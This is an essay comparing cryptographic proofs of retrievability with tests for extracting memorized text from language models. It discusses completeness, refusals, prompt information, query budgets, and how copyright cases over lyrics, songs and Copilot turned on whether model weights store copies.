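If a client can't recover a file, the server will usually fail its audits, but there are rare exceptions. In the sentinel scheme, a server might destroy the file but happen to leave the checked sentinels intact. Paterson and colleagues describe another exception in a scheme like Shacham and Waters's, where each tag depends on a secret number α. A server that guesses α can pass its audits even if the file can't be recovered. If α has q possible values, the guess is right with probability 1/q.

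In the earlier example with two blocks, α was 4, and the correct answer was 31 with a tag of 174. A server that had guessed α could answer 32 and raise the tag by 4 to 178, and the client would accept. It could keep passing audits with false answers, and nobody could recover the file from them. Paterson and colleagues conclude that no theorem can guarantee extraction from every program that passes. They instead average a program's success rate over all the keys that fit what the server has seen, so one lucky guess counts for very little.

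A server that has the file and follows the protocol always passes the audit, a guarantee that Dodis and colleagues call completeness. A failed audit therefore shows that the server has lost data or isn't following the protocol, and the client has reason to complain in either case.

Extraction tests have no completeness guarantee, because ordinary training does not ensure that a model that holds a text will produce it when prompted. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of a set of passages that it had produced earlier. *Extracting books from production language models* reports attempts to extract eleven books that were still in copyright. Most of these experiments recovered 10% or less, but the paper makes no general claim about how much of such books can be extracted.

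A developer could remove this difference only by training the model to recite any memorized text on request. That model would be a storage server, and tests on it wouldn't show how much memorized text an ordinary model holds.

### Servers and chatbots that refuse

The 2007 definition assumes that the client can question a fixed snapshot of the server, because a server can pass every audit and still refuse to return the file. Juels and Kaliski could only imagine a client with such access, for example through a backup tape from a dishonest server. The assumption is true for a model with published weights, such as Llama, because anyone can download the weights, ask as many questions as they like, and start again from the same state.

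Users of a commercial chatbot can query only the whole system, which may include filters and a model trained to refuse some requests. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that the design of the whole system determines whether a model that has memorized a text outputs it. A company could therefore change the results of an extraction test by changing a filter, without changing the model's weights.

Refusals have opposite effects in the two fields. In proofs of retrievability, a dishonest server answers the audits but then refuses the extraction, so the client is too confident that the file is available. In memorization research, a chatbot refuses during the test itself, so the tester may conclude that the model has memorized less than it has.

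Access to the weights would solve the chatbot problem, so this difference is the easiest of the eight to remove technically, but the company would have to agree or a court would have to order it. Plaintiffs may not need such access if simple prompts already produce the text; it matters more when those prompts fail. In the case over song lyrics, OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify the specific parts of the text stored in the model. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that the court rejected this argument and found it enough that the model produced recognizable lyrics when asked questions such as what a given song's lyrics were.

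### Help for the extractor

In a proof of retrievability, the extractor receives the client's secret key, which in the sentinel scheme contains no information about the file. Juels and Kaliski also assume that the file includes an authentication code, which lets the client check that it has recovered the right file without keeping a copy.

Testers of language models usually supply much more information than the verifier in a proof of retrievability does. In the standard prefix test, the prefix is as long as the suffix to be recovered, and the tester compares the output with the original text. A prompt found by search can supply even more information about the target text, because the search uses that text.

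A long prompt is not a problem if it omits the content being tested for. GEMA also sued Suno, a company whose AI system generates songs, over six well-known songs. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that GEMA tested the system by entering each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, but specified nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The Munich court recognized original elements of the songs in the results and ruled out coincidence because of the songs' length and complexity.

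GEMA had supplied the lyrics, so this test could not have shown that the model had memorized them. But the case concerned only the musical compositions. The lyrics may still provide some information about the music, because their line lengths and stresses limit the rhythms that fit. A tester could measure this by entering the lyrics of songs written after the model's training and checking how often the system produced melodies close to the real ones.

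The same comparison with unseen material works for text and removes most of the difference between the two fields. Testers can also use shorter prompts, as in the experiment that recovered *Harry Potter* from six tokens and some chapter headings. They could even check outputs without a copy of the book by comparing hashes of short passages, but this would find only exact matches, because changing one comma changes the hash.

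### Recovery that takes too long

The results for *The Da Vinci Code* roughly parallel the distinction between knowledge soundness and information soundness. The 12.3% of the novel that someone could recover within the query budget corresponds to knowledge soundness. Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorized about another 56%, but nobody could realistically extract it by sampling, so that portion is more like a file with only information soundness.

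Giving an extractor unlimited time has different consequences for a file and a language model. Even with unlimited time, an extractor can't identify a 1-gigabyte file from the client's 28-byte hash alone, so a successful extraction still shows that the server had nearly all the file's information.

A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, however small. With unlimited tries, it would eventually produce any book, including books written after its training, and a tester with a copy of the book could recognize the right output. If recovery at any speed were enough to show that a model holds a book, every such model would hold every book.

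Some people dismiss extraction as luck, arguing that a monkey at a typewriter would also produce Shakespeare eventually. Cooper and colleagues reply that the relevant question is how many tries a text takes compared with similar text that the model never saw. For passages that would take more tries than the budget allows, this comparison is the only evidence of memorization, since nobody has recovered them by sampling.

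Better search methods, such as beam search, can make some passages feasible to extract. But a faster method would need its own comparison with unseen text, because it might also make that text easier to produce.

The two fields also limit extraction time differently. Dodis and colleagues require the extractor's running time to grow no faster than a polynomial, and count that time only when the server passes the audit. A polynomial limit allows a mathematical proof but may still permit impractical running times. Cooper and colleagues chose 100,000 tries as an example of a realistic limit. Their limit is easier to relate to a real attacker, but a different choice would change how much of the novel counts as extractably memorized.

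### Who wants to be believed

A storage provider wants its clients to believe that it has their files, but it may save money by deleting them. The more serious mistake for a client is to trust a server that has lost the file, because after a false alarm the client can usually repeat the audit or download the file.

Unlike storage providers, AI developers often have a motive to deny that they store the data. In the lyrics case, Mondaq reports, OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific texts but reflect statistical patterns in the training data. Suno made a similar argument about "mathematically learned patterns and generalized features". The Munich court rejected both arguments.

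An American case shows what a developer can gain from this description. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, claiming that the coding assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the required names and copyright notices. National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of these claims on 16 September 2026. Relying on the complaint's description of Copilot, the court reasoned that Copilot learns from existing works and creates new ones, unlike a search engine that retrieves stored copies. The programmers therefore hadn't shown that anyone removed notices from copies of their code. The court was interpreting a rule about copyright notices, so its decision doesn't settle whether a model's weights contain copies.

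Many other cases could depend on similar questions. Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI, and write that the status of the weights may determine whether many language models are legal.

The difference in motive matters because proofs of retrievability protect against a server that pretends to have a file, but not against one that pretends not to have it. A client who wanted proof that a provider had deleted a file would be in the same position as an author who wants proof that a model doesn't contain their book. The provider could keep a secret copy and answer every question as if it had none, and no series of questions can rule this out for either servers or language models.

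For an author or a patient whose text may be in a model, the worse mistake is therefore to conclude that the model doesn't hold it. But according to Cooper and colleagues, researchers accept missing more memorization in order to make fewer false claims of it, because they consider false claims worse.

This caution is reasonable when someone uses the evidence to support a claim against a developer, because a test with few false positives protects the developer from an unjustified finding. Cooper and colleagues note that litigants now often cite research on memorization, sometimes without checking whether it supports their claims. Plaintiffs also want the court to believe that the model holds their work.

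The same test is much less useful for supporting a developer's claim that a model has memorized little, because a low result could mean that the test misses most of what the model has memorized. The developer would also have to report how often the test finds text that the model is known to have memorized. The prefix test on ChatGPT would have found such text only rarely.
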